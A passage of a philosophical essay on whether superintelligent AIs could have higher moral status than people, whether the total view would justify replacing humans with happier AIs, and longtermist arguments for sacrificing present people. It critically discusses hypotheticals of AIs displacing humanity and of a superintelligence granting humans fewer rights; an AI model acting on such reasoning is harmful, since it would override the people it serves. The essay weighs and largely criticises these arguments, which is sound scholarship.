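If persons are already inviolable, it is hard to see how any being could have a higher status. Agar reports Jeff McMahan's answer that nobody is absolutely inviolable. Most people would permit killing a few to prevent a nuclear disaster, as in Parfit's example of the power station. Persons are therefore inviolable only to a very high degree, and some other being could be inviolable to a higher one. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others. A being that nobody may kill even to save 10,000 people would then have a higher status.

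Buchanan's idea of a threshold may also leave room for a higher status, depending on the kind of threshold. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. Beyond a strong threshold, no increase in ability changes a being's status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate increases make no difference, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that places students by a test. Students in the intermediate class can vary considerably in ability, but a much better speaker belongs in the advanced class. Perhaps all ordinary adults are in one class and a superintelligence would be in the next. The equality we recognise among humans fits either kind of threshold, because nobody has met a being far above the human range.

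Agar thinks the weak threshold is more likely. A rock has little or no moral status, a sheep has some, and a person has more. He thinks practical reasoning, like mathematics, can always improve, so moral status is unlikely to stop rising at personhood. Buchanan objected that nobody can say what a higher status would depend on. Agar replies that we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the higher kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. We would have to defer to more intelligent beings, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

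But mathematicians can prove that equation in a few lines that a patient layman can follow. We would have less reason to believe a superior being if it announced a moral truth that we could not follow and that benefited it. Agar asks us to defer only to sincere beings, but people have sincerely held many self-serving beliefs about animals and about one another. His induction from three cases, one of them a rock, is also weak.

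Different treatment does not always show a difference in moral status. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) argues that a being's status rises only when we owe it a new type of consideration. Genetic modification has lengthened the lives of some mice by up to 65 percent. Their keepers have to feed them for longer, but that is not a new type of consideration. A superintelligence might likewise need its own power station without having a higher status than the people who run it.

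### Agar's case against creating our superiors

Agar calls beings of higher status "post-persons" and believes it would be wrong to create them. He assumes they would treat people exactly as people deserve, but he worries that people would deserve less once post-persons existed.

We allow the sacrifice of persons, he says, only in "supreme emergencies", to prevent a disaster, and not in "supreme opportunities", to gain a great benefit. Nobody may perform lethal experiments on patients, even to cure a terrible disease, but researchers do perform them on rhesus monkeys. If post-persons stood to us as we stand to monkeys, they might permissibly experiment on us to cure their own diseases, and we would make good subjects because we would be closely related to them. We could not count on sharing the benefits, since nobody puts a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's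 treatment developed through experiments on monkeys.

People might also lose political power without being physically harmed. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that we think it acceptable for adults to run institutions far too complicated for children to take part in. On the same grounds, enhanced beings might be entitled to replace our institutions with ones we could not understand.

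Agar therefore describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings". We have no duty to create them, and if we don't create them, their needs will never exist. The sacrifices that post-persons later imposed would be just, so people could not complain about them, but they could complain about the decision to create beings with such claims.

The argument depends on why it is wrong to kill a person in a supreme opportunity. If it is wrong because she is capable of practical reasoning, she keeps her protection when post-persons arrive, since she can still reason as well as before. But if it is wrong because nobody has a higher status than she does, she loses her protection as soon as somebody does. Agar thinks her protection depends on her rank, because this fits how we treat other living things. We feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to find cures for people.

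The pattern fits the other explanation equally well, though. Carrots cannot suffer, and monkeys, as far as we know, cannot hold anyone to account. A human patient could still demand a justification from a post-person and refuse the experiment. She would have the same plans as before post-persons existed, and the same objection to dying. It would be odd if she lost her right not to be cut open when nothing about her had changed.

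Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes what Agar concludes from it. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar's post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Douglas argues that the right comparison is with a world where people treat monkeys only as morality allows and give them any compensation it requires. Monkeys might do quite well there. Douglas adds that people who became post-persons might benefit.

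He also argues that the good lives of post-persons could outweigh the harm to us. He imagines a godlike observer who can add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that the observer would be acting wrongly. This example is less persuasive when applied to our own decision about whether to create post-persons, because we would be in the position of the animals rather than the observer, and unlike the animals we can object.

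Douglas makes a good point about mistreatment, but Agar still has a case for caution. Agar claims only a moderate probability that post-persons would be bad for us, and nobody knows how much compensation they would owe us. Even a moderate probability of becoming their laboratory animals is a good reason not to create them, unless there is a strong reason to do so.

### Should the last threshold be at human level?

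Buchanan's threshold puts humans in the highest category, which is convenient for us. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if a critical threshold lay near the human level. The coincidence is smaller than it seems, because Buchanan's threshold lies wherever beings become able to ask for and give reasons. Anyone who can ask where it is has already crossed it. This explains why we are above that threshold, but it doesn't rule out a higher one.

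To show that, Buchanan's defenders have to explain why better reasoning would not bring more protection. They can answer that reason matters here because it gives a person a say in what happens to her, which the consent tests were meant to secure. A genius may give better reasons for refusing an experiment, but her refusal is no more binding than anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could be "impeccably sinless", with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect will to act on it. We might trust such a mind with more responsibility, but the law does not treat murdering a saint as a worse crime than murdering a man who breaks his promises.

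This is a good argument about rights not to be killed, used or deceived. It is less useful to a rescuer who can save only one of two victims, because leaving one to die does not override anyone's refusal. How much each victim has to lose may then matter.

The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively proposes doing without levels of moral status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes his Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. It can still be right to save a human before a dog, because the human's interests are stronger. The model rules out superpatients, but it doesn't protect people against superbeneficiaries, whose interests could exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's.

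In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan defends a graded view. As Shulman and Bostrom report it, he weights each interest by the moral status of the being that has it, and this status depends on the being's psychological abilities and potential. The same amount of suffering can therefore matter less in a mouse than in a person. He accepts that it could matter more in a superhuman mind, since such a mind could have a higher degree of the abilities that give humans their status.

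If status rose smoothly with ability, it would also vary among humans. Suppose one woman scores 90 on a scale of the relevant abilities and another scores 110. If they had equally bad headaches, the second woman's would count 22 percent more, and a doctor with one aspirin should give it to her. Hardly anyone accepts this. A graded view can avoid it if status rises in wide steps, like the classes in Agar's language school, with all ordinary adults on the same step. But its defenders would then need a reason for making the steps that wide, other than to get the answer we want about humans.

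Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities are a problem for both kinds of view, because many of them cannot reason about what to do or hold anyone to account. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, notes that most philosophers think such people deserve no less regard than ordinary adults. Philosophers who base status on reasoning therefore usually count something besides present ability, such as a being's potential or the group it belongs to. This may also support the status of humans in general relative to superior minds. If potential counts, and technology could one day turn people into post-persons, ordinary people already have some of what gives post-persons their status.

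### When superior minds differ in kind

Schwitzgebel asks what we would owe to an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, or of achievements as unimaginable to us as cryptocurrency is to a sea turtle. He considers two answers and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps we should save such an AI before ourselves in an emergency and give up our right to equal representation in government. Or perhaps humans have already crossed "the final threshold" and should "stand proudly beside them as moral equals".

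A superior mind may count for more when we decide whom to rescue, but not when we decide who governs. An AI's enormous capacity for pleasure is at least a reason to pull it out of a fire first, since it has so much to lose. But that capacity doesn't entitle the AI to govern us, just as people who enjoy life more don't get extra votes.

A being could also have some of the abilities that matter without the others. Humans seem to exceed other animals in feeling, reasoning and achievement, so we have never had to decide which counts most. Schwitzgebel imagines a planet-sized machine that feels immense pleasure but never has a thought, and minds that reason brilliantly but have no emotions. On some theories such beings would rank above us, while on others they would not be persons at all. The idea of "higher moral status" depends on a single scale, which may not exist.

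Discounting an AI's claims because it might not be conscious does not always protect humans. In one of Schwitzgebel's cases, a rescuer can save either five humans or six robots that might be persons. If she thinks there is a 15 percent chance that they are, and discounts their claims accordingly, the six robots count as 0.9 of a person and she saves the humans. A hundred robots would count as 15 people, and she would save them instead. Schwitzgebel is dissatisfied with this method because it gives the robots second-class treatment if they really are persons. If a single robot were a superbeneficiary with a thousand times as much to lose as a human, it would still count as 150 people after the discount.

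He and his co-author Mara Garza recommend against building AIs whose claim to human-level consideration is unclear. Agar's argument would also rule out building an AI whose status was clearly higher than ours.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) propose a way to settle an AI's standing without first deciding whether it is conscious. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people are full and equal members of society if they have two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both powers without feeling anything, although they do not think any current system has them. In their view, such an AI would be a person and would "share our own moral status".

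Because Rawls's account sets a threshold, it would give a superintelligence with an exceptional sense of justice the same standing as a citizen with an ordinary one. If well-being requires feeling, an AI that felt nothing could be our political equal without being a superbeneficiary, since resources would not improve its life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think equality would require identical treatment, because artificial persons would differ from us in what they needed to keep existing and in their reasons for cooperating. But Rawls's account concerns political justice, so it does not settle whom a rescuer should save first.

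A superintelligence might not agree that people were its equals. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists principles that a sentient superintelligence could hold. Under the "gradualist principle", it would give fewer rights and resources to species less sentient than itself. Under "recurprocity", it would treat us well in the hope that its own successor would do the same for it. Van Belle has equally high confidence in both, but he admits that he has no empirical evidence for any of the principles, so his confidence levels are guesses.

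He also calls the gradualist principle speciesism, but a superior mind could rank others by how much they can feel, regardless of species. It would then be applying to us a standard that many people already apply to mice. To answer it, we would need to argue that humans have crossed a threshold that mice have not, and that no further threshold separates us from the superior mind, rather than accuse it of prejudice.

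## Does counting total well-being turn people into containers?

On the total view, a common way of adding up well-being, replacing us with successors who were only slightly happier could make the world better, even if they had no higher moral status than ours and were not utility monsters. The view holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, whoever has it. Suppose that ten billion people each have 80 points of well-being ahead of them, and that someone could replace them, instantly and painlessly, with ten billion conscious AIs that would have 90 points each. The sum would rise from 800 billion to 900 billion, so the world would be better on the total view, although every human being would have lost all the well-being ahead of them.

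Suppose that the same person could instead improve the lives of the ten billion people who already exist, so that each had 90 points of well-being still to come. The sum would again be 900 billion, so the total view would rank this outcome as equal to the first, even though most people would call the first a massacre.

The total view only ranks outcomes. It supports carrying out the replacement if we add the utilitarian claim that we should bring about the best outcome we can. Utilitarians have practical reasons to distrust proposals for a massacre, since the forecast of 90 points may be wrong and the panic would be terrible. Those reasons would disappear if the forecast were certain and nobody saw the replacement coming, but most people would still think it monstrous.

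### Cups and what they hold

Chappell's *Value Receptacles* quotes the most famous version of the objection, from the political philosopher John Rawls: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." It is sensible for a woman to have a bad tooth pulled, accepting an hour of pain for years of comfort, because she experiences both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were one such patient. In the replacement, ten billion people bear the loss and ten billion others enjoy the gain, so the gain does not compensate anyone who lost.

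Tom Regan gave the objection its best-known image in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He compared a living being, as utilitarians see it, to a cup that may hold sweet or bitter liquid. On this view, the liquid has value and the cup is a mere receptacle.

Peter Singer used the same image, although he is a utilitarian. In *Practical Ethics* he considered whether a farmer does wrong by painlessly killing an animal that has had a good life, if he breeds another just as happy to replace it. On the total view, Singer wrote, "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken", provided that another can hold the contents. This claim, called replaceability, is that nothing of moral weight is lost when one being is replaced by another with as much well-being. Singer did not extend it to beings who are aware of themselves and have wishes about their own future. He thought they were more than receptacles,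 because death frustrates those wishes.

Torres has used the objection against longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that utilitarians see people as containers to fill with well-being and to multiply. Torres gives an example in *A Harmful Idea*. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million births on the same date. If the same amount of happiness would be missing in each case, the total view ranks the two results as equally bad. Torres thinks they are no more alike than a best friend dying and someone called Jack never being born.

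*A Harmful Idea* replies to Avital Balwit, a researcher who had defended longtermism, and reproduces much of her essay. In her essay, she complains that Torres ignores how much longtermists differ in their moral theories. She is right that the container objection affects longtermists only to the extent that they rely on the total view. For those who do, the stakes are enormous, because the future could hold astronomical numbers of people.

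### Why "instrumental" is the wrong word

Torres also told *Current Affairs* that, on the utilitarian view, "We matter only instrumentally, only as a means to an end." That is not quite what the total view implies. A hermit might grow his own food, never meet anyone and enjoy his life. He does nothing for anyone else, yet on the total view his 80 points of well-being count in full and for their own sake. A Dataist, who values people for what they contribute to processing data, would not value him. Torres's criticism therefore fits Dataism much better.

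The hermit's well-being consists in his own life going well, so he does not produce it as a hive produces honey. *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes a related point from the philosopher Seth Lazar, that aggregate well-being "just is all the individual well-being taken together". Lazar therefore suspects that it would be a straw man to describe utilitarians as valuing the sum for its own sake and each person's share only as a means.

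Chappell thinks that such an attitude is possible, and that we have it toward our own feet. Most of us would not care whether we got a massage on the left foot or the right, if both were equally pleasant. We want the pleasure, and each foot is just a place to have it. We would value the left foot's pleasure only for contributing to our total pleasure, and it would contribute by being part of that total, not by *causing* more pleasure somewhere else. Chappell calls this "constitutive instrumentality". Someone could regard people in the same way, but this is a special sense of "instrumental", and it is less misleading to say that such a person regards people as replaceable.

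If the hermit died and an equally happy hermit moved into his hut, total well-being would stay the same. A critic could object that the total view is wrong about why the first hermit mattered, because it treats him as a place where happiness occurs. She could also object that it is wrong about whether killing him to free the hut is permissible. A utilitarian may be able to answer one objection without answering the other.

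### Caring about each person separately

Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, concedes that some versions of it deserve the complaint about why people matter. He imagines a utilitarian who relieves Bob's agony because she wants the universe to contain less pain. Helping Bob is incidental to her. She would still want to get rid of some pain of his even if she came to believe it was good for him. Chappell finds this attitude perverse, but points out that a utilitarian can instead hold that pain is bad *because* it is bad for the person who feels it.

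That change is not enough by itself. In another of his examples, Connie has two poisoned patients and enough antivenom for one. The total will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Connie may believe that the antivenom is good for whoever gets it, but she is still making a deep mistake. She should feel torn, because both people need saving and she will have to fail one of them.

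Chappell traces Connie's mistake to her theory of value. She thinks only one thing matters for its own sake, the sum of everyone's well-being, and her only desire is to increase it. He proposes that a utilitarian should have as many desires as there are people, one for Bob's well-being, another for Sally's, and so on. He calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism, and Connie's version token-monistic.

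Trading one person's well-being for another's leaves something to regret in a way that trading money does not. If you invest $5 and get back $10, you have nothing to regret, because the money mattered only as part of your wealth. If you do something that helps Sally greatly but harms Bob to a lesser degree, her gain may outweigh his loss, but Bob is still worse off, and a good utilitarian will be sorry for his sake.

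This is a convincing answer to the complaint that utilitarians must misdescribe why people matter. Chappell goes further in *Separate people have independent value*, arguing that we can fully respect people as separate only if we think five people dying under torture is five times worse than one. It would be hard to say that the fifth victim counted if her death made the outcome no worse.

But this answer does not prevent the replacement. Suppose the person who can carry it out is a utilitarian of Chappell's kind. He has ten billion separate desires, one for each human being, and regrets the loss of each person. If he also wants each AI to have its 90 points, the balance still favours the AIs, and he goes ahead. Chappell allows that critics may still reject utilitarianism for its verdicts about which acts are right. He claims only that they should stop calling the trade-offs themselves a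 sign that utilitarians treat people as mere means.

He is right about that on Parfit's test, since a man who grieves for each of his victims does not regard them as tools, but grieving for them does not give them a say in what happens to them.

### Can utilitarians put a price on death?

Chappell has a separate reply about death and replacement. Most people would not welcome the news that someone had died in her prime and been replaced by someone slightly happier. He suggests that a utilitarian can agree, by treating death as bad in itself when it interrupts important plans and projects. The future happiness she misses would then be only part of the loss.

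In the example, the AIs are ahead by 10 points each. If the ruin of a person's plans counts for more than 10 points, the replacement makes the world worse, and a utilitarian should oppose it. But this is a weak guarantee, because high enough AI well-being would still outweigh the ruined plans. If the AIs would have 200 points each, the ruined plans would have to count for more than 120. The loss would also be smaller if the replacement took place over several generations, as Shiller proposes, because people would live out their lives and finish most of what they had started. Chappell's amendment therefore protects the people in the hut today much better than it protects the human species.

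The humans in the example also differ from the AIs in that they already exist, and Chappell discusses this difference in general terms. We can want a particular woman to keep her 80 points for her sake, but we cannot yet want an AI to have its 90 for *its* sake. He thinks that our concern for merely possible people has to be impersonal, a wish on behalf of the world, and that if we never create them there is nobody to feel sorry for. Even so, he argues that respect for separate persons does not require us to put actual people first, and he leaves open whether we should do so for other reasons.

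### Counting only those who can lose

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The replacement would be far worse for ten billion human beings. If it never took place, no AI would be worse off, because none would exist. The AIs' 900 billion points therefore give us no reason to go ahead, and this would still be true if each AI had 9,000 points instead of 90.

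Ordinary thinking often works this way. When engineers make a road safer, most of the resulting well-being will probably belong to the descendants of the people they save, yet nobody counts those descendants when deciding whether a crash barrier is worth the money. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, takes this example from the philosopher John Broome. Broome argued for years against leaving such people out, but admits that he still finds it intuitive to do so. Most of us also accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong reason not to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, but no duty to create one just because she would be happy.

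The difficulty is to say whose well-being counts. Frick examines several answers:

- Presentists count only people who exist now. This blocks the replacement, but it also implies that the misery of a future child, or of an AI we are about to build, gives us no reason not to create it.
- Actualists count everyone who ever lives, given what we actually do. Suppose you must create either J, who will suffer agony for 25 years, or K, who will suffer it for 50. If you create J, then J counts and K does not, so you should have created K. If you create K, you should have created J. Whichever you do turns out to be wrong, although J's shorter agony is obviously the lesser evil.
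- Necessitarians count the people who will exist whatever we choose. In the version Frick discusses, they also count any suffering we create, which explains the procreation asymmetry.

All three face the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous and Shiller uses as the starting point of his case for replacement. Suppose a woman who conceives now will have a moderately happy child, X. If she waits, she will have a different and much happier child, Y. Waiting would be no burden to her, and almost everyone thinks she should wait. But if she has X, she harms nobody, because X has a good life and would not otherwise have been born, and Y never exists. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse building AIs with barely tolerable lives when it could just as easily have built different, happy ones.

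Person-affecting views also give little reason to object to a peaceful end to humanity. Balwit asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Besides the distress of people who wanted children, she thinks it would be a further loss that no one would be left to laugh at a joke or listen to music. Torres replies that it would not, since nobody would be there to miss these things. This reply is consistent, but it is awkward for a critic of succession. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing would be wrong if each human generation were willingly smaller than the last and the final one died content among its machines.

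### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick wants to keep the asymmetry and still tell the woman to wait. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), which began as the first chapter of his dissertation, he argues that most philosophers have misunderstood *how* well-being matters. They treat it as something to promote, so that making an existing person happy and creating a new happy person are two ways of doing the same thing. Frick thinks this makes people look like "fungible receptacles", or interchangeable containers.

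Hardly anyone thinks of other values in this way. We want people to treat one another justly, but nobody proposes creating more people so that there will be more justice. Promises are an even closer comparison. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason to walk it, and if I know I'll be out of town, I have a reason not to promise. But being able to walk it doesn't give me a reason to promise. Similarly, a climber on Mount Everest needs an oxygen mask and should stay home without one, but having a mask doesn't give anyone a reason to climb.

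Frick argues that our reasons to make people happy are conditional in the same way. They depend on the existence of the person who would benefit, since her well-being matters only because *she* matters. We have reason to ensure that *if* we create someone, her life is worth living. We can comply by giving her a good life or by not creating her, and when a good life is impossible, we can comply only by not creating her. In the replacement, each human being already exists, so we have a reason to protect her 80 points. The possible AIs' 90 points give us no reason to create them, so they don't count against protecting the humans.

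For the woman deciding when to conceive, he adds what he calls the Selection Requirement. If she is going to have a child, she has a reason to have the happier one. This does not give her a reason to have a child in the first place.

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) judge Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) is more critical, arguing that Frick's analogies with promising and similar cases fail, and that acting for people's sake does not rule out reasons to create them.

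*Against Conditional Beneficence* contains the most damaging objection to Frick's view. Frick must accept that a child's misery can count against creating her even though she does not exist yet, because she would exist in the world we are trying to avoid. Chappell replies that a happy child would equally exist in the world we might try to create, so her happiness should be able to count in favour of creating her. He also objects to what the comparison with promises suggests about people. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one only leaves things as they were. If the same were true of creating people, a world full of happy people would be no better in itself than a barren rock.

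I think Frick's best examples hold up against this better than his explanation of them, so a defender of humanity might adopt a weaker view than his. On that view, a possible being's happiness gives us some reason to create it, but a much weaker reason than an existing person's happiness gives us to protect that person.

In the example, she can rule out the replacement by counting the AIs' well-being at less than eight-ninths of its full value. If the AIs would have 900 points each, she would have to count it at less than about 9 percent. Like Chappell's penalty for death, such a discount no longer rules out the replacement if the successors are happy enough.

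Pummer offers another compromise in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He holds that the happiness in a possible life can make it permissible to create that life, but not obligatory. This explains why parents may have a child whose life will include some suffering, and why nobody has to. On this view, we would be free to build happy AIs but not obliged to make room for them.

### Children, successors and the order of events

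Frick's conditional reasons are strongest against killing or dispossessing people who are already alive, and may be weaker as protection for the next generation. Suppose everybody now living will die of old age, and the Earth will then have room for either ten billion human children with 80 points each or ten billion AIs with 90. None of them exists yet, so this choice has the same form as the woman's choice between X and Y, and the Selection Requirement seems to favour the AIs.

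The requirement applies only when all else is equal, and all else would not be equal for people who wanted grandchildren. We may also be unable to use it to compare such different beings. Chappell asks whether Frick would have us create worms that enjoy 100 percent of the well-being open to a worm rather than people who enjoy 99 percent of theirs. To avoid this, Frick needs a single scale for every kind of life, on which the AIs score higher. Chappell suggests limiting the requirement to cases where the same scale naturally applies. If humans and AIs fell outside that limit, the AIs' extra 10 points would give us no reason to prefer them, but we would also lose part of the solution to the non-identity problem.

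Frick has a further reason to prefer human children. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity itself has final value. Fanciullo, summarising him, compares this to the value of great works of art and wonders of nature. This reason to keep humanity going does not depend on how happy each new human being would be. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick's argument with G. A. Cohen's case for conserving valuable things that already exist.

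Person-affecting views and conditional reasons discount the AIs' well-being only while the AIs are just a possibility. Once ten billion of them exist, each has 90 points to lose, and their claims are as real as ours. If the Earth could then support only one of the two populations, a person-affecting view that simply added up losses would favor the AIs, because they would stand to lose 900 billion points and we would stand to lose 800 billion. Somebody who wanted to replace humanity could therefore build the AIs first and then use those totals to justify replacing us. To object at that point, we would need a reason not to kill people that holds even when killing them would prevent a greater loss to others.

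## May people living now be sacrificed for a vast future?

People sacrificed for distant descendants never meet those who benefit, whereas a person who dies to make room for a happier successor might at least have met that successor. Philosophers worried about sacrifices for distant descendants long before anyone proposed filling galaxies with minds.

### Builders who never move in

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, published a year before his formula of humanity, Kant called it "strange" that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He argued that one life is too short to develop human reason fully, so Nature needs a long series of generations, each passing on what it has learned. Only the last will live in the building on which all the others worked. Kant found this puzzling but thought it unavoidable in a species that survives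 while its members die.

The planner in Kant's essay is Nature, and the builders contribute "unintentionally" while they pursue their own purposes. Kant thought that even wars served the plan by driving states toward a league of nations, but that this was Nature's intention and not man's. So although the essay may seem to let history do what Kant forbade people to do, it makes the purpose claim without permitting any ruler to treat his subjects as mere means.

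Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical in exile, was less patient with the idea in *From the Other Shore*, written around the failed revolutions of 1848. In the book, an older man asks a young idealist whether he would condemn people alive today to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Caryatids are the stone women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples. The older man thinks an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that people should work for something nearer, such as a wage or the pleasure of the work itself. In a Japanese study of the book, Tsuguo Togawa warns that it is contradictory and that its sceptical speakers do not simply speak for Herzen.

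The New York Review of Books attributes a different objection to Herzen and his friends, that evil means destroy good ends, so people who abolish the liberties they have in the hope of purer ones later will end up with neither. This objection is a prediction, and a better plan could answer it. The complaint about the caryatids would still apply even if the promised future were certain to arrive.

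John Rawls discussed both Kant and Herzen in *A Theory of Justice* and found their unease natural but misplaced. He thought it neither just nor unjust that later generations gain from earlier ones, since nobody can send benefits back to the dead. A society can still be unjust in how much it demands of each generation, and Rawls feared that utilitarianism would require too much. Suppose a poor generation could give up 10 units of well-being to provide one extra unit for each of a hundred richer generations. Total well-being would rise by 90 units, so the total view favours the sacrifice.

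Rawls's just savings principle limits how much people living now must sacrifice for future generations. As Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* explains, a society first accumulates the wealth it needs to support just institutions, and then only has to maintain it. Saving more is generous but not a duty.

Rawls had more trouble explaining why a generation should save at all. In his later account, each generation adopts the saving principle it would want all earlier generations to have followed. One objection is that the first generation has no predecessors, so it would save without benefiting from anyone else's saving. Picchio argues that a proper account of the reasoning removes this objection. Mogensen reports in *The good news about just saving* that philosophers widely think Rawls's theory of justice between generations has failed.

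Even so, the limit itself is attractive because a duty to leave *enough* for later generations, unlike a duty to leave *as much as possible*, does not grow without end as their number increases. But Rawls was writing about savings and took for granted that there would be later generations, so his principle offers little guidance on how much people should give up to make sure there are.

### Ten billion expected lives

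In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying the colonisation of space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Each might power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human lives for every century of colonisation, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If the inhabitants had to be biological, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion potential lives a second.

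Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put minimising existential risk ahead of speeding up colonisation, even though this argument seems to favour haste. An existential risk is the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions might hasten or delay colonisation by years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 percent of it, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it.

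The argument also works with a smaller estimate of future lives. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the Earth might support a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each lived for a century, that would make 10¹⁶ lives. An action that raised the chance of this future by one in a million would add ten billion expected lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶), which is more than the number of people now alive.

If expected lives were all that mattered, killing a billion people to gain that one-in-a-million improvement would still produce an expected net gain of nine billion lives. The billion deaths would almost certainly achieve nothing. Critics of the total view would say that it treats possible people as containers for well-being. A modest discount for possible people would not change the result much. Even if each possible life counted for a thousandth of an actual one, the improvement would still be worth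 ten million deaths.

By this calculation, killing one person would be justified if it raised the chance of a good future by just over one in 10¹⁶. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether a particular murder would raise the chance or lower it. People could therefore use the calculation to excuse almost anything, even though it cannot guide their decisions at this scale.

The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A president who took the arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany, roughly 80 million people, to save an expected ten billion future lives.

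### Torres, Balwit and the disputed passage

Torres used Häggström's worry in a 2021 attack on longtermism, arguing that the view can justify almost any means because so much future value is at stake. Balwit replies in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres quotes selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but he was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians", and Balwit says Bostrom is not even a consequentialist. Bostrom also called a collapse from which civilisation could recover "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next line he suggested that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Häggström supports longtermism, and Balwit reports that he resents how Torres used his work.

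The most bitter dispute concerns a few sentences in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. He suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Torres wrote that these lines could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy.

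Balwit answers that Beckstead considered both lives equally valuable in themselves and was comparing their effects on future people. She adds that other things are not equal, because a donation goes further in a poor country. As a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.

She is right about what Beckstead meant. He ranked the two rescues by their instrumental value and treated the two people as having equal final value. But her reply about donations depends on prices. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life in a poor country and $500,000 in a rich one. The cheaper rescue is the better choice unless the expensive one does more than a hundred times as much good. Someone who believes that effects on the far future matter far more than anything else has no principled reason to rule that out. Most people would object to a doctor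 who chose between two equally sick patients by asking which was more likely to invent something.

The factual claim is also doubtful. Balwit notes that many longtermists expect the greatest existential risks to come from advanced technologies such as AI and engineered organisms. Since rich countries develop most of these technologies, their greater innovation could be a reason to think that an additional life there does less for the long-run future.

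Balwit also denies that longtermists use their philosophy to justify harm, or that they will. She points out that many of them joined the movement to reduce suffering, give regularly to charity and avoid eating meat. But their character gives little assurance about how other people who adopt the philosophy will use it. The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to longtermist causes, counts against Balwit's prediction, though it does not refute the philosophy. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. A former colleague testified that Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing on utilitarian grounds had failed.

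Her better argument is that longtermists take more than one moral theory seriously. They have published warnings about fanaticism, the tendency to let tiny chances of enormous value decide everything, and many of them distrust any extreme act that only one theory recommends. How much this helps depends on how they combine the theories. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 10 percent chance of being true, and multiplies the lives at stake by that chance, will count ten billion expected lives as one billion, which is still enough to justify destroying Germany. That person can avoid this conclusion by giving each theory influence in proportion to its credibility, no matter how much value the theory assigns to an outcome. Utilitarianism then has a tenth of the votes in a kind of moral parliament, and the other theories can outvote it.

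### Do moral constraints survive large stakes?

A moral constraint is a rule, such as the rule against killing innocent people, that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considered constraints in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they argued that even non-utilitarians should prioritize the far future. Their main example is a philanthropist who can fund research that makes extinction less likely. She would kill nobody and break no promises by funding it, so constraints give her no reason to refuse.

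However, Greaves and MacAskill also try to persuade non-utilitarians by arguing that constraints and personal freedoms matter less by comparison as the stakes rise. Many people accept something like this in wartime. But this premise makes constraints less useful as a defence against Torres, since longtermists believe that a great deal is at stake.

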